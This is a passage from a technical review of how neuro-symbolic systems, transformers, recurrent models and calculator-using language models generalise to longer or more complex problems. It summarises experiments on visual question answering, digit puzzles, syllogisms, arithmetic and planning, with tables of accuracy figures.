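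The only labels for the concepts were the answers to the questions. Training began with short questions about scenes of at most three objects and became gradually harder. To test transfer, Mao and colleagues trained on scenes with fewer than six objects and on questions whose programs were less than five steps deep. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. TbD and IEP also follow a program, but carry out its steps with neural modules. MAC uses no explicit program, and Mao and colleagues did not test it on deeper questions.

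| System | Small scenes, short questions (as in training) | Small scenes, all questions | All scenes, short questions | All scenes, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| IEP | 96.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| MAC | 97.3 | – | 92.9 | – |

TbD matched the neuro-symbolic system on the training conditions but was 7 points worse on the hardest ones. Both systems almost always received correct programs, so the gap must come from how they represented the objects and carried out the steps. This is good evidence that concepts learned in small scenes still work in larger ones, and that fixed operations can run for more steps without losing accuracy.

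*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* is weaker evidence about language. For every system with explicit programs, Mao and colleagues trained the parser on the full dataset beforehand, including the long questions, and then froze it. They also trained the object detector separately, on 4,000 images with a box around each object, which may have included crowded scenes. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes the result as direct generalisation to more complex scenes and questions, but this is accurate only for the parts of the system that process images and compute answers. The experiment does not show how the system would handle a question form that was new to its parser. It also left out questions that required counting more than six objects, because the other systems could not count that far.

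New combinations of shape and colour were harder. In another test, the training cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow and the training cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swapped the two sets of colours. Mao and colleagues report that a system trained directly on these images learns to tell shapes apart by colour, so it does badly after the swap. Like the reasoning shortcuts in digit sums, this wrong grounding fits the training data. They avoided it by reusing the parts of the network that had learned to extract shape and colour in earlier training, and keeping them frozen. Accuracy was then 98.8% on the original colours and 98.9% on the swapped ones. The program was correct throughout, and transfer depended on whether the network identified cubes by shape.

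### Recognising symbols and reasoning with them

Shahid and Rothe drew logic puzzles as small greyscale images to test whether recognising symbols is enough to handle new combinations of them. They compared three models based on Logic Tensor Networks, in which small trained networks evaluate conditions such as whether two cells contain different digits.

The baseline, which Shahid and Rothe call "grounding-only", produces the whole solution in one step. Their own model works in several steps, keeping a table with the probability of each digit in each cell. At every step it calculates how far the table breaks the rules, adjusts the probabilities three times to reduce the violation, and pushes each cell towards a definite digit. Another small network decides when to stop. Training compares the table with the correct solution after every step, over 5 to 20 steps per puzzle. The third model uses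 the same step-by-step procedure but receives the correct symbols instead of an image.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Test | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | One-step model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digits | Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 8 | 62 |
| New rules | Sudoku | KenKen, with arithmetic conditions | 22 | 52 |
| Longer deductions | Puzzles that need simple strategies | Puzzles that need complex strategies | 4 | 36 |

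Shahid and Rothe conclude from these results that correct grounding is necessary for handling new combinations but not sufficient. The results support the second claim better than the first. Both models read about 95% of the training digits correctly, yet the step-by-step model did far better on every test, so recognition alone can't explain the difference. But misread digits could still have caused some failures, because at 95% accuracy a model reads all 30 clues of a puzzle correctly only 21% of the time. Mulamba and colleagues' exact solver completed only 15% of Sudoku grids when given the most probable digits from a classifier of about this quality.

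Two of the study's own results conflict with the claim that correct grounding is necessary. The step-by-step model named almost none of the new digits correctly, yet it solved 62% of the puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that the network placed images of different unseen digits in separate clusters, so the model could distinguish a 7 from an 8 without identifying either. That is enough for Sudoku, which only requires digits to differ, because a valid grid stays valid if every 7 becomes an 8 and every 8 a 7. "Solved" here presumably means that the grid is consistent, since a model that misnames the digits can't output the right ones. The same swap would break a KenKen solution, because KenKen's rules add and multiply the digits.

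The other conflicting result is that the model given the correct symbols did worse than the model that had to read images. It solved 8 fewer puzzles out of 50 on average, and its score for satisfying the rules was 0.45, compared with 0.76. Shahid and Rothe suggest that noisy readings during training forced the reasoning part to become more robust. That is plausible, but it supports training on images and is not evidence that the symbols must be correct. An exact solver could only benefit from receiving the correct symbols.

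Two of the tests involve new parts as well as new combinations. The digits 5 to 9 never appeared as training clues, and the training puzzles had no arithmetic rules. Shahid and Rothe's own formal condition is that the parts should be equally common in training and test. The test with longer deductions comes closest to meeting it.

The four-premise argument assumes exact rules that run until there is an answer. The study doesn't contradict that argument, but it is a warning that not every model with rules meets the assumption. An exact Sudoku solver doesn't need separate rules for the complex strategies, because they all follow from the requirement that digits differ. Such a solver may take longer on a harder puzzle, but it still reaches the right solution if the clues are right.

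### Exactness as a criterion

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose in *Exactness at Inference* that a system generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. By this criterion, an approximation that merely fits the training examples would not generalise, however accurate it is on them.

Their simplest example is a network trained to compute x² for values from −3 to 3. A common type of network computes a function made of joined straight pieces, and beyond the training range it continues the last piece. At x = 3 the curve has a slope of 6, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 it gives 591 instead of 10,000. The same type of network can learn the absolute value of x perfectly, because that function consists of two straight pieces.

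An output can meet the criterion without being a definite symbol. DeepProbLog outputs probabilities, but it calculates them exactly from those the network supplies. Rounding a network's output to yes or no does not make the network exact. Rocha and colleagues add that a result is limited by every fitted component used to calculate it. DeepProbLog's sums are exact given the digit probabilities, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on the perception network.

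They also derive a bound on how errors build up over several stages. If stage k has an error of at most ε_k and stage j magnifies any error it receives by at most a factor L_j, the final error is at most

Σ ε_k × Π L_j, where the product goes over all stages j after k.

If each of 20 stages adds an error of 0.0001 and none magnifies the error it receives, the total error is at most 0.002. If each stage can also double the error it receives, the bound rises to about 105. An exact stage adds no error of its own, so a chain made entirely of exact stages stays correct at any length.

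Rocha and colleagues use the criterion to sort existing systems. Logic Tensor Networks fail it because trained networks evaluate their conditions when the system answers. ∂ILP passes because it writes out its learned rules and then discards the network. This agrees with the poor results of Shahid and Rothe's baseline, but whether a system passes depends on how it is used. In MNIST addition, for example, a Logic Tensor Network only classifies the digits, and ordinary arithmetic adds them.

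The paper sorts neuro-symbolic systems using argument and other people's results. It does not test the criterion on them, and its own experiments fit simple curves. Rocha and colleagues say the criterion is not a theorem and specify what would refute it, such as a system that relies on a fitted approximation but still exactly matches the true process on test cases chosen to make it fail.

Neural Logic Machines come close to such a case. They use fitted networks when they answer, yet they made no errors on instances four or five times as large as those in training. As with the learned addition steps, this is probably because larger problems bring no new kinds of input. Any three people have the same possible combinations of true and false facts in a large family as in a small one. The network trained on x², by contrast, has to process values unlike any in its training data. A fitted component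 can therefore support transfer if harder problems only reuse its familiar inputs, which is what the premise about reading requires of the perception network. The criterion is most useful as a warning about components that receive new kinds of input.

### Longer chains and shorter ones

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, examined chains of reasoning directly, using syllogisms. These are inferences from four kinds of statement about two groups: that all members of the first group belong to the second, that none do, that some do, or that some do not. Chains of "all" statements can be any length. For example, "all a are b", "all b are c" and "all c are d" together imply "all a are d".

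The experiments separate two abilities, recursion and composition. Recursion means handling longer chains than those in training, which is a form of length generalisation. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues define composition as handling shorter chains than those in training, because a model that understands a long argument should also understand its parts. This definition is narrower than usual. All seven types of inference occurred in training, so the study doesn't test new combinations of inference types.

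They trained two language models, Google's small FLAN-T5-base and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both far weaker than current models. Each problem contained about 40 statements, with invented words in place of a, b and c so that knowledge of the world could not help. In one task, the models had to pick out exactly the statements needed to prove a conclusion. In the other, they had to supply a statement for a proof by contradiction, which assumes that the conclusion is false and derives two statements that can't both be true. To test the two abilities, the researchers removed the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths of each type from the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new sets of statements.

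| Task and model | Short chains, lengths in training | Short chains, lengths left out | Long chains, lengths in training | Long chains, lengths left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking statements, T5 | 99 | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Picking statements, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| Contradiction, T5 | 99 | 67 | 76 | 71 |
| Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

Leaving the long chains out of training lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, so recursion worked about as well as it could, given that the models also struggled with long chains they had trained on. Leaving out the short chains lowered accuracy by 13 to 32 points, and the drop varied a lot between types of inference. On a plain chain of "all" statements, T5 fell only from 100% to 99% in the picking task. On an inference that joins two chains to a "some are not" statement, T5 fell from 96% to 35%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from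 91% to 20%.

Part of this failure comes from overly long answers. When GPT-4o-mini had seen only long chains, it sometimes picked all the right statements along with about five unnecessary ones. Counting those answers as correct raises its score on short chains from 76% to about 85%. The same change adds only 2 points for T5. More seriously, both models often made up statements that were not in the problem.

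A system with explicit rules has neither difficulty. The rule that connects "all a are b" with "all b are c" applies in the same way to a chain of two statements or twenty. The hybrid model of Vargas Guzmán and colleagues uses such rules to construct every proof, and the language models only propose statements that are likely to matter and a likely contradiction. If the prover can't find a proof from those statements, it starts again with the full set. A bad suggestion can therefore waste time but can't produce a wrong answer.

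On about 2,000 conclusions, the prover alone needed roughly 500,000 steps per proof. With suggestions from models trained on chains of all lengths, or on all but the long ones, it needed about 250. With suggestions from models that had never seen short chains, it needed about 500 (GPT-4o-mini) or 1,300 (T5). So when its neural part generalised badly, the hybrid system lost little of its speed advantage over the prover alone, and no accuracy.

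However, the size of the speed-up depends on a weak starting point. Without guidance, the prover searches more or less at random, while standard methods can quickly connect "all" statements by finding a route through the links between them. The step count also leaves out the time spent running the language models. The design matters more than the speed. In the hybrid prover, the facts arrive as text and the neural network affects only the order of the search, whereas in DeepProbLog the network supplies the facts, so a misread digit changes the answer.

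### When the knowledge stops holding

In all these experiments the rules still held on the harder problems. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a model worse.

This can happen without any fault in the network. Suppose a network learns to read digits from single-digit sums, and a person attaches the usual program for adding longer numbers. Someone then uses the system to add times on a digital clock. For 2:45 plus 1:30 it calculates 245 + 130 = 375, or 3:75, instead of 4:15. The network has read every digit correctly and the program has run to completion, but it carries minutes over at 100 instead of 60, an error that no single-digit sum could have revealed. If the minutes are random, the program is right for about 51% of pairs, because their minutes add up to less than 60.

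Learned rules can have the same weakness, and a test on larger instances may not expose it. To build their family trees, Dong and colleagues repeatedly chose two single people and married them. If nobody marries twice, children with the same father always have the same mother. A system could then learn either that a person has a sister if their father has another daughter, or that they have one if their mother has another daughter, and either rule would be correct on every tree. The two rules give different answers for half-sisters in a family with a second marriage. A tree of 100 people built in the same way can't show which rule the system has learned.

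Knowledge can also be incomplete. Rocha and colleagues argue that this is less dangerous in a symbolic system, which abstains when it lacks a necessary fact, so a person can find and fill the gap. A network answers every question, even when it has no basis for an answer. They acknowledge that a symbolic system may also decline questions that a network would have answered correctly by analogy.

However, not every system with rules abstains. Neural Logic Machines, like many logic programs, treat any unlisted fact as false. If the list omits someone's father, the system answers that the person has no father, without marking this as a guess. Such gaps do more damage as reasoning gets deeper. If a family record contains 99% of the parent links, all the links needed for a conclusion are present 98% of the time when it needs two, but only 90% of the time when it needs ten. Errors from misread digits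 compound in the same way.

Incomplete rules can sometimes be detected from their poor fit to the training data. Rocha and colleagues had a program search for a formula that fitted 1,200 points generated by sin(x² + y²). When the program could use sine, it found the exact formula, with practically zero error. Without sine, its best formula had an average squared error of 0.022, clearly too large for data without noise. The clock example gives no such warning, because the rules fit the easy cases perfectly.

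A few labelled examples of the harder task can reveal a false rule without any further training. The program for decimal numbers would get all of ten random sums of clock times right only about once in a thousand attempts. Rare exceptions are much harder to catch. If a rule fails in one case in a hundred, ten examples will reveal a failure less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of revealing one takes about 300 examples.

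## Networks without built-in rules, and language models that call tools

Most of the systems so far that solved much larger problems than their training problems had explicit rules, written by a person or found by a search. The networks without rules, such as the LSTM in the experiments on longer sums, usually learned from final answers alone. A different architecture or more informative training data might have helped them. In principle, a network needs no explicit rules if it learns one step that is correct at every length and repeats it as often as the problem requires.

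### Why transformers struggle with longer inputs

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on all the tokens before it. A recurrent network has only a fixed-size memory, so it must update that memory as each token arrives.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared the two designs on the simple task of adding up a list of numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number m. With m = 5, the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has the running results 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. The researchers trained small networks from scratch in three ways. One group learned from the final answer only. A second group wrote out all the running results after reading the whole list, which is a form of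 chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A third group gave each running result as soon as it had read the corresponding number.

The longest training lists had 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, and the test lists were twice as long. The table gives the scores for m = 5, on a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is perfect. A state-space model is a recurrent network that updates its memory with mostly linear calculations.

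| Network | Final answer only | Running results after the list | Running results alongside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | At most 4 | At most 4 | At most 4 |
| LSTM | 84 to 100 | At most 4 | 100 |
| Dense state-space model | 100 | At most 4 | 100 |

The transformer did no better for any other value of m from 2 to 100, even with up to 16 million training examples. It could learn the task at the training lengths. About 1,700 examples were enough when m was 5, the lists had up to 20 numbers, and the running results came after the list.

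The amount of training data needed helps to explain the failure. When the longest training list grew from 5 numbers to 20, the transformer needed 1,700 examples instead of 148. The LSTM, given running results alongside the list, needed 80 instead of 153, because a longer list contains more examples of the same step. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a separate network for each length and compared their combined number of examples with the number one network needed to learn every length. A single network that reuses one step should need fewer examples than the separate networks combined, but the single transformer with chain of thought needed more than three times as many. It had apparently learned a different method for each length, so it had no method for a length it had not seen.

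Recurrent networks are not always better. They failed when they had to write the running results after the list, probably because a fixed-size memory cannot hold a long list.

One remedy is to make the transformer repeat its layers. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a puzzle in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs. The network has to name the colour each person holds at the end. The training problems had 2 to 10 swaps, and the network learned only from the final positions. The looped versions applied the same block of layers once for each swap. The table shows the percentage of problems in which all five colours were right.

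| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 7 layers | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Larger ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped transformer, 1 layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Larger looped transformer, 4 layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |

All the networks were close to 0% on 40 to 80 swaps. Errors accumulating at a constant rate per swap can't explain the drop. At a constant rate, the best network's 99.4% on about 15 swaps would imply about 99% on 30 swaps, but it got 35.1%. The learned step must have become less reliable on longer inputs.

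The form of the input also mattered. The small looped network reached 90.6% accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps when each swap was a single token and the network received no explicit position signal. Adding a standard position signal cut accuracy to 18.0%, since positions beyond the training range were new to the network. When each swap was a short sentence, accuracy was 0.3% with the position signal, and without it the network didn't even learn the training task.

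### Puzzles with long solutions

In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, T5-small and GPT-2, to solve puzzles one move at a time. They trained the models on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. The table gives the best result for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | New puzzles of sizes 1–7 | Puzzles of sizes 8–10 |
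|---|---|---|
| Block World (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 97.3 | 81.0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| River Crossing | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only Block World tests transfer, because the models never learned the other three puzzles at the training sizes. In Block World, a model can check a move by looking at the top of one stack, and solution length grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

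Mannem and colleagues explain the pattern partly with the compounding formula, (1 − ε)^L for an error rate of ε per move and a solution of L moves. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so even an error rate of 0.1% would leave only about a 36% chance of success. But the models failed with two disks, which take three moves, so compounding can't be the main cause. Having only about 33 Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the training set may have mattered more.

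### Copying the steps of an algorithm

Training data can also show the network how to solve a problem. The usual model for such data is the Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. The table has an entry for each combination of internal state and symbol under the head, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the tape.

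In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a Python program for each of 18 tasks, including addition, sorting and finding the shortest route through a graph. Each program recorded its steps as it ran. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model with seven billion parameters, to produce such records for new problems.

The records have three features borrowed from the Turing machine. They list every step in order, including every pass through a loop. Each step is small enough to contain no loop of its own. Before each calculation, the model copies the values it needs into the record, because a transformer can't overwrite what it has already written and the original values get further away as the record grows. To add one column of digits, for example, the model would write down the two digits and the carry before the result.

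The addition task used numbers with random lengths and optional decimal points. The model trained on numbers of 10 to 30 digits. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy achieved with two older training data formats, one that labels each digit with its position and one that writes the numbers backwards, ones digit first.

| Training data | 10–30 digits | 31–40 digits | 41–50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
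| Records of an algorithm | 97.0 | 92.5 | 86.5 |
| Position labels | 57.0 | 34.5 | 24.0 |
| Reversed digits | 39.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |

That is real transfer, though over a modest range. Some of the drop in accuracy also comes from length alone. At a constant error rate per digit, 97.0% accuracy on numbers averaging 20 digits would imply about 93% on numbers averaging 45.

All three features contributed. On a population growth task, a model trained on problems with up to 10 steps solved 84.4% of problems with 26 to 50 steps. Without the copied values this fell to 67.6%, without the small steps to 61.2%, and without the complete listing to 54.0%. The wording of the records made little difference. On tasks where the model did not fully transfer to longer problems, replacing a fifth of the short training examples with longer ones usually brought accuracy close to its maximum, but the long test problems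 were then no longer new to the model.

Training the model on one task barely improved its performance on another, even when both used the same kind of algorithm.

Hua and colleagues add that several closed models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, solved the paper's problems well without this training. So even in 2025, not all language models failed on 50-digit sums. The closed models' success isn't evidence of transfer from short problems, because the companies don't publish their training data, which may well have included long sums.

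### A small agent that learns decimal arithmetic

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a far smaller model that made no errors at all in their tests. It works on an unlimited grid of cells, like a person with squared paper. At each step, it looks at one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Its memory is a short list of numbers, h. If the current cell contains the symbol x, the agent computes

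new memory = A(x) h, scores for the symbol to write = B(x) h, scores for the move = C(x) h,

and takes the symbol and the move with the highest scores. A, B and C are learned tables of numbers with a separate part for each symbol. For decimal addition, h has 20 entries and the whole model has 8,900 parameters.

The team wrote an expert program for each task and trained the agent to predict the expert's next symbol and move. The agent saw everything the expert wrote but not the expert's internal state, so it had to learn what to remember, such as whether there is a carry.

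| Task | Training examples | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested, without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

The tests stopped at these lengths because the graphics processor ran out of memory. Adding two 2,450-digit numbers took the agent about 12 million steps, compared with at most 70 in training. If one step in a million had gone wrong at random, practically every such sum would have been wrong.

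The team used few test problems, about 110 for decimal addition at the greatest length, but chose hard ones. Most added two numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777 + 555, where every column produces a carry. Regular patterns like these can expose errors that random numbers miss. An older network, the Neural GPU, learned binary addition from answers alone and could add random numbers of 2,000 digits, yet it failed on some regular patterns only a few digits long.

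Even so, tests can't prove that the agent follows the expert's method for every input. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two such machines always behave alike. An addition rule written by a person, however, can be proved correct.

The comparison with a handwritten rule must also account for the expert program, which already adds numbers of any length. The team set the size of the agent's memory to the number of internal states in that program, 20 for decimal addition and 108 for decimal multiplication. The agent then had to recover a method that people had already written, using a record of every visible step.

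### Recurrent models with an external memory

A recurrent model with a fixed-size memory can't add long numbers on its own, however well it is trained. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *To Infinity and Beyond* for all tasks in which the number of likely answers keeps growing with the size of the problem. For example, a 1,000-bit memory has about 10^301 possible contents, and everything the model writes after reading the problem depends on what the memory holds at that point. Two 400-digit numbers have more possible sums than that, so the model must get most of them wrong. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help, because those steps come from the same memory.

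The limit disappears if the model can reread the problem. Malach and colleagues gave their models a tool for placing pointers on the input, moving them one token left or right, and reading the token under them. To add two numbers, the model moves a pointer along each number, reads one digit from each and writes the result for that column. The researchers trained the models on scripted records of this procedure, including every command to the tool.

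The table shows the longest test length at which each model solved more than 5% of problems, and its accuracy at that length. In the multiplication tasks, only the first number gets longer. In the logic task, the model has to work out the output of a network of AND and OR operations.

| Model | Multiply by one digit, trained on up to 10 digits | Multiply by two digits, trained on up to 10 digits | Logic network, trained on up to 10 nodes |
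|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (state-space) | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 98% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 500 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 100% |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits, 79% | 14 digits, 12% | 1,000 nodes, 5% |
| Mistral (transformer with a limited window) | 13 digits, 25% | 20 digits, 33% | 500 nodes, 9% |

After training on addition with numbers of up to 5 digits, Mamba and the LSTM added 1,000-digit numbers without error. A solution counted as correct only if every step matched the algorithm. The transformers had the same records and the same tool but did not extrapolate, so a good record isn't enough for every architecture. Limiting memory isn't enough either, because the Mistral version could attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens and still failed.

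Transfer was weaker on the Tower of Hanoi. The best of ten Mamba runs, trained on up to 8 disks, solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles. A 12-disk solution takes 4,095 moves, so this success rate corresponds to only one error in about 5,700 moves. The other models solved 8-disk puzzles but none with more disks.

Malach and colleagues also tried a task without a fully scripted method, in which a model had to repair a program by passing a variable through a chain of files. The training programs had up to 16 files, and the training data partly consisted of records of a larger language model doing the repairs. The transformer did better on small programs, succeeding more than 90% of the time. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, provided it had learned to work interactively, testing the code and editing a few files at a time.

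### How long the training examples must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study theoretically how much short examples can reveal. Their learners see every input up to some length with its correct yes-or-no label, and choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. If the true rule is a machine with n internal states, all inputs up to length 2n − 2 are enough to identify it, because any two machines with at most n states each that disagree on some input also disagree on one no longer than that.

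A machine that checks whether a row contains an odd number of 1s has two states, so rows of up to two symbols are enough to identify it. These include rows of length one, which reveal the swap of 0 and 1 that went undetected in the example with only pairs of images. Tracking a remainder after division by 5 takes five states, so lists of up to eight numbers should be enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to 30 numbers, and the models still failed, which suggests that the data contained enough information but the models learned the wrong rule.

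No such formula exists for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets. If one did, a computer could decide whether two grammars are equivalent by checking every string up to the required length, but provably no program can decide this in general. The guarantees also assume a search for the simplest hypothesis, which ordinary network training does not perform.

### Comparison with writing a rule

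In every successful case, people supplied information about the structure of the task. The table shows what they supplied and how far each model generalised.

| Model | Training length | Test length | Correct answers | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer (Jung and colleagues) | 2–10 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 35% | One loop per swap, one token per swap |
| LSTM (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Up to 30 numbers | 60 numbers | 100% | The correct running result after every number |
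| Qwen2.5-7B (Hua and colleagues) | 10–30 digits | 41–50 digits | 86.5% | A program that writes out every step |
| Grid agent (Papazov and colleagues) | Up to 3 digits | 2,450 digits | 100% | An expert program's visible steps and its number of states |
| Mamba with pointers (Malach and colleagues) | Up to 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% | A script for long addition and a tool for reading single digits |

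The last three rows required more knowledge than the rule in DeepProbLog, because somebody had to write a complete algorithm and a way of recording it. For adding long numbers alone, that algorithm takes less computation and is more reliable than any network trained to copy it. A learned version is more useful when the input varies in ways that are hard to program, as when Hua and colleagues phrased each type of question in more than 20 ways. It also helps when people or models have solved examples of a task but nobody has written down the method, as with the program repairs.

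The LSTM needed less help, and with m = 5 it did well even when trained on final answers alone. Its architecture still assumes that the same update applies to every number in the list. Deep Symbolic Learning makes the same assumption by using one table for every column.

### Passing the sum to a calculator

A tool can also contain the rule itself. The language model then only has to work out which calculation the question requires and pass the numbers to a calculator. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described an early system of this kind from AI21 Labs, in which a language model sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database.

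A language model that calls a calculator is similar to the neuro-symbolic models in the earlier sections. Its input is text instead of images, the operation and the numbers are the symbols, and the calculator supplies the rule. The calculator makes no mistakes, so every wrong answer comes from passing it the wrong numbers or operation.

The team trained the model on 40 single-digit problems, all phrased like "How much is 5 plus 3?", and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. The table compares its addition with that of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. GPT-3 had no calculator, but its prompt included examples of the same length as the test problems.

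| Digits in each number | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with calculator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | Not tested |

The model made no mistakes on about 440 additions. On multiplication, it made one mistake in 50 six-digit problems and none at other lengths. Longer numbers were easy to handle because the model only had to copy them, and copying nine digits is much like copying one.

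Changes to the language hurt performance far more. The next table shows some of the weakest results on test questions that differed from those in training.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in digits | Numbers in words | 15.6 |
| "How much is x over y?" | "The ratio of x and y is" | 72.7 |
| Addition | Division | 47.7 |
| Division | Multiplication | 23.0 |
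| One operation | A sum that contains a product | 1.0 |

Some of these averages combine runs with very different results. The 72.7%, for example, has a standard deviation of 46.5 points, because the new phrasing worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. Models handled many other changes well. A model trained on addition passed on 96% of subtractions and 97% of multiplications correctly, and one trained on numbers in words handled digits 98.7% of the time. Models trained on problems with one operation also handled most problems with two. The worst failures came from sentences that put one operation inside another, like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?"

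So the calculator solved the problem of length, but the model still had trouble reading the question. These figures are for a 2022 model, and training on more kinds of question would probably have fixed most of the failures, since the model did well on each kind once it had trained on it. Tool use has since become common. Malach and colleagues write that language models now rarely work without tools, and the models in their repair task ran and edited code instead of sending two numbers to a calculator.

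### The same problem in a different notation

Training on easy problems can also help language models solve harder ones when the form of the problem stays the same. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, report this for planning problems, but find that models have much more trouble with a change of notation.

Lin and colleagues used problems that involve finding the shortest time in which someone can finish a task when some steps can run in parallel. If boiling eggs takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and mixing them takes 2 and has to come last, then with enough people the salad takes 12 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. They wrote each problem as an everyday description, as a graph of steps and dependencies, and as Python code with its input. The same method solves all three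 versions.

They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one notation and tested them on all three. Three of the four training methods taught the model from example answers, and the fourth used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. All four usually improved performance in the training notation, but none reliably transferred the skill to the other two. Larger models showed the same pattern. After training only on graphs, a small model given an everyday description often just added up all the times, which would give 17 minutes for the salad.

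Training on graphs still helped as preparation. The table shows the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on everyday descriptions, after 80 steps of reinforcement learning in total.

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 69.8 |
| Graphs, then descriptions | 78.2 |
| Descriptions, then graphs | 43.1 |

The model trained first on graphs matched GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that had no special training on these problems. The graph-trained model had learned to compare several chains of steps, whereas the model trained only on descriptions often picked one chain and stopped. Training first on code didn't help on the planning problems, because the small model had not learned the code version well.

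The model learned a method from training on graphs, but could apply it to descriptions only after further training on descriptions. A system with explicit rules would need only a new model to read the problem, because the same program for finding the longest chain works on all three notations.
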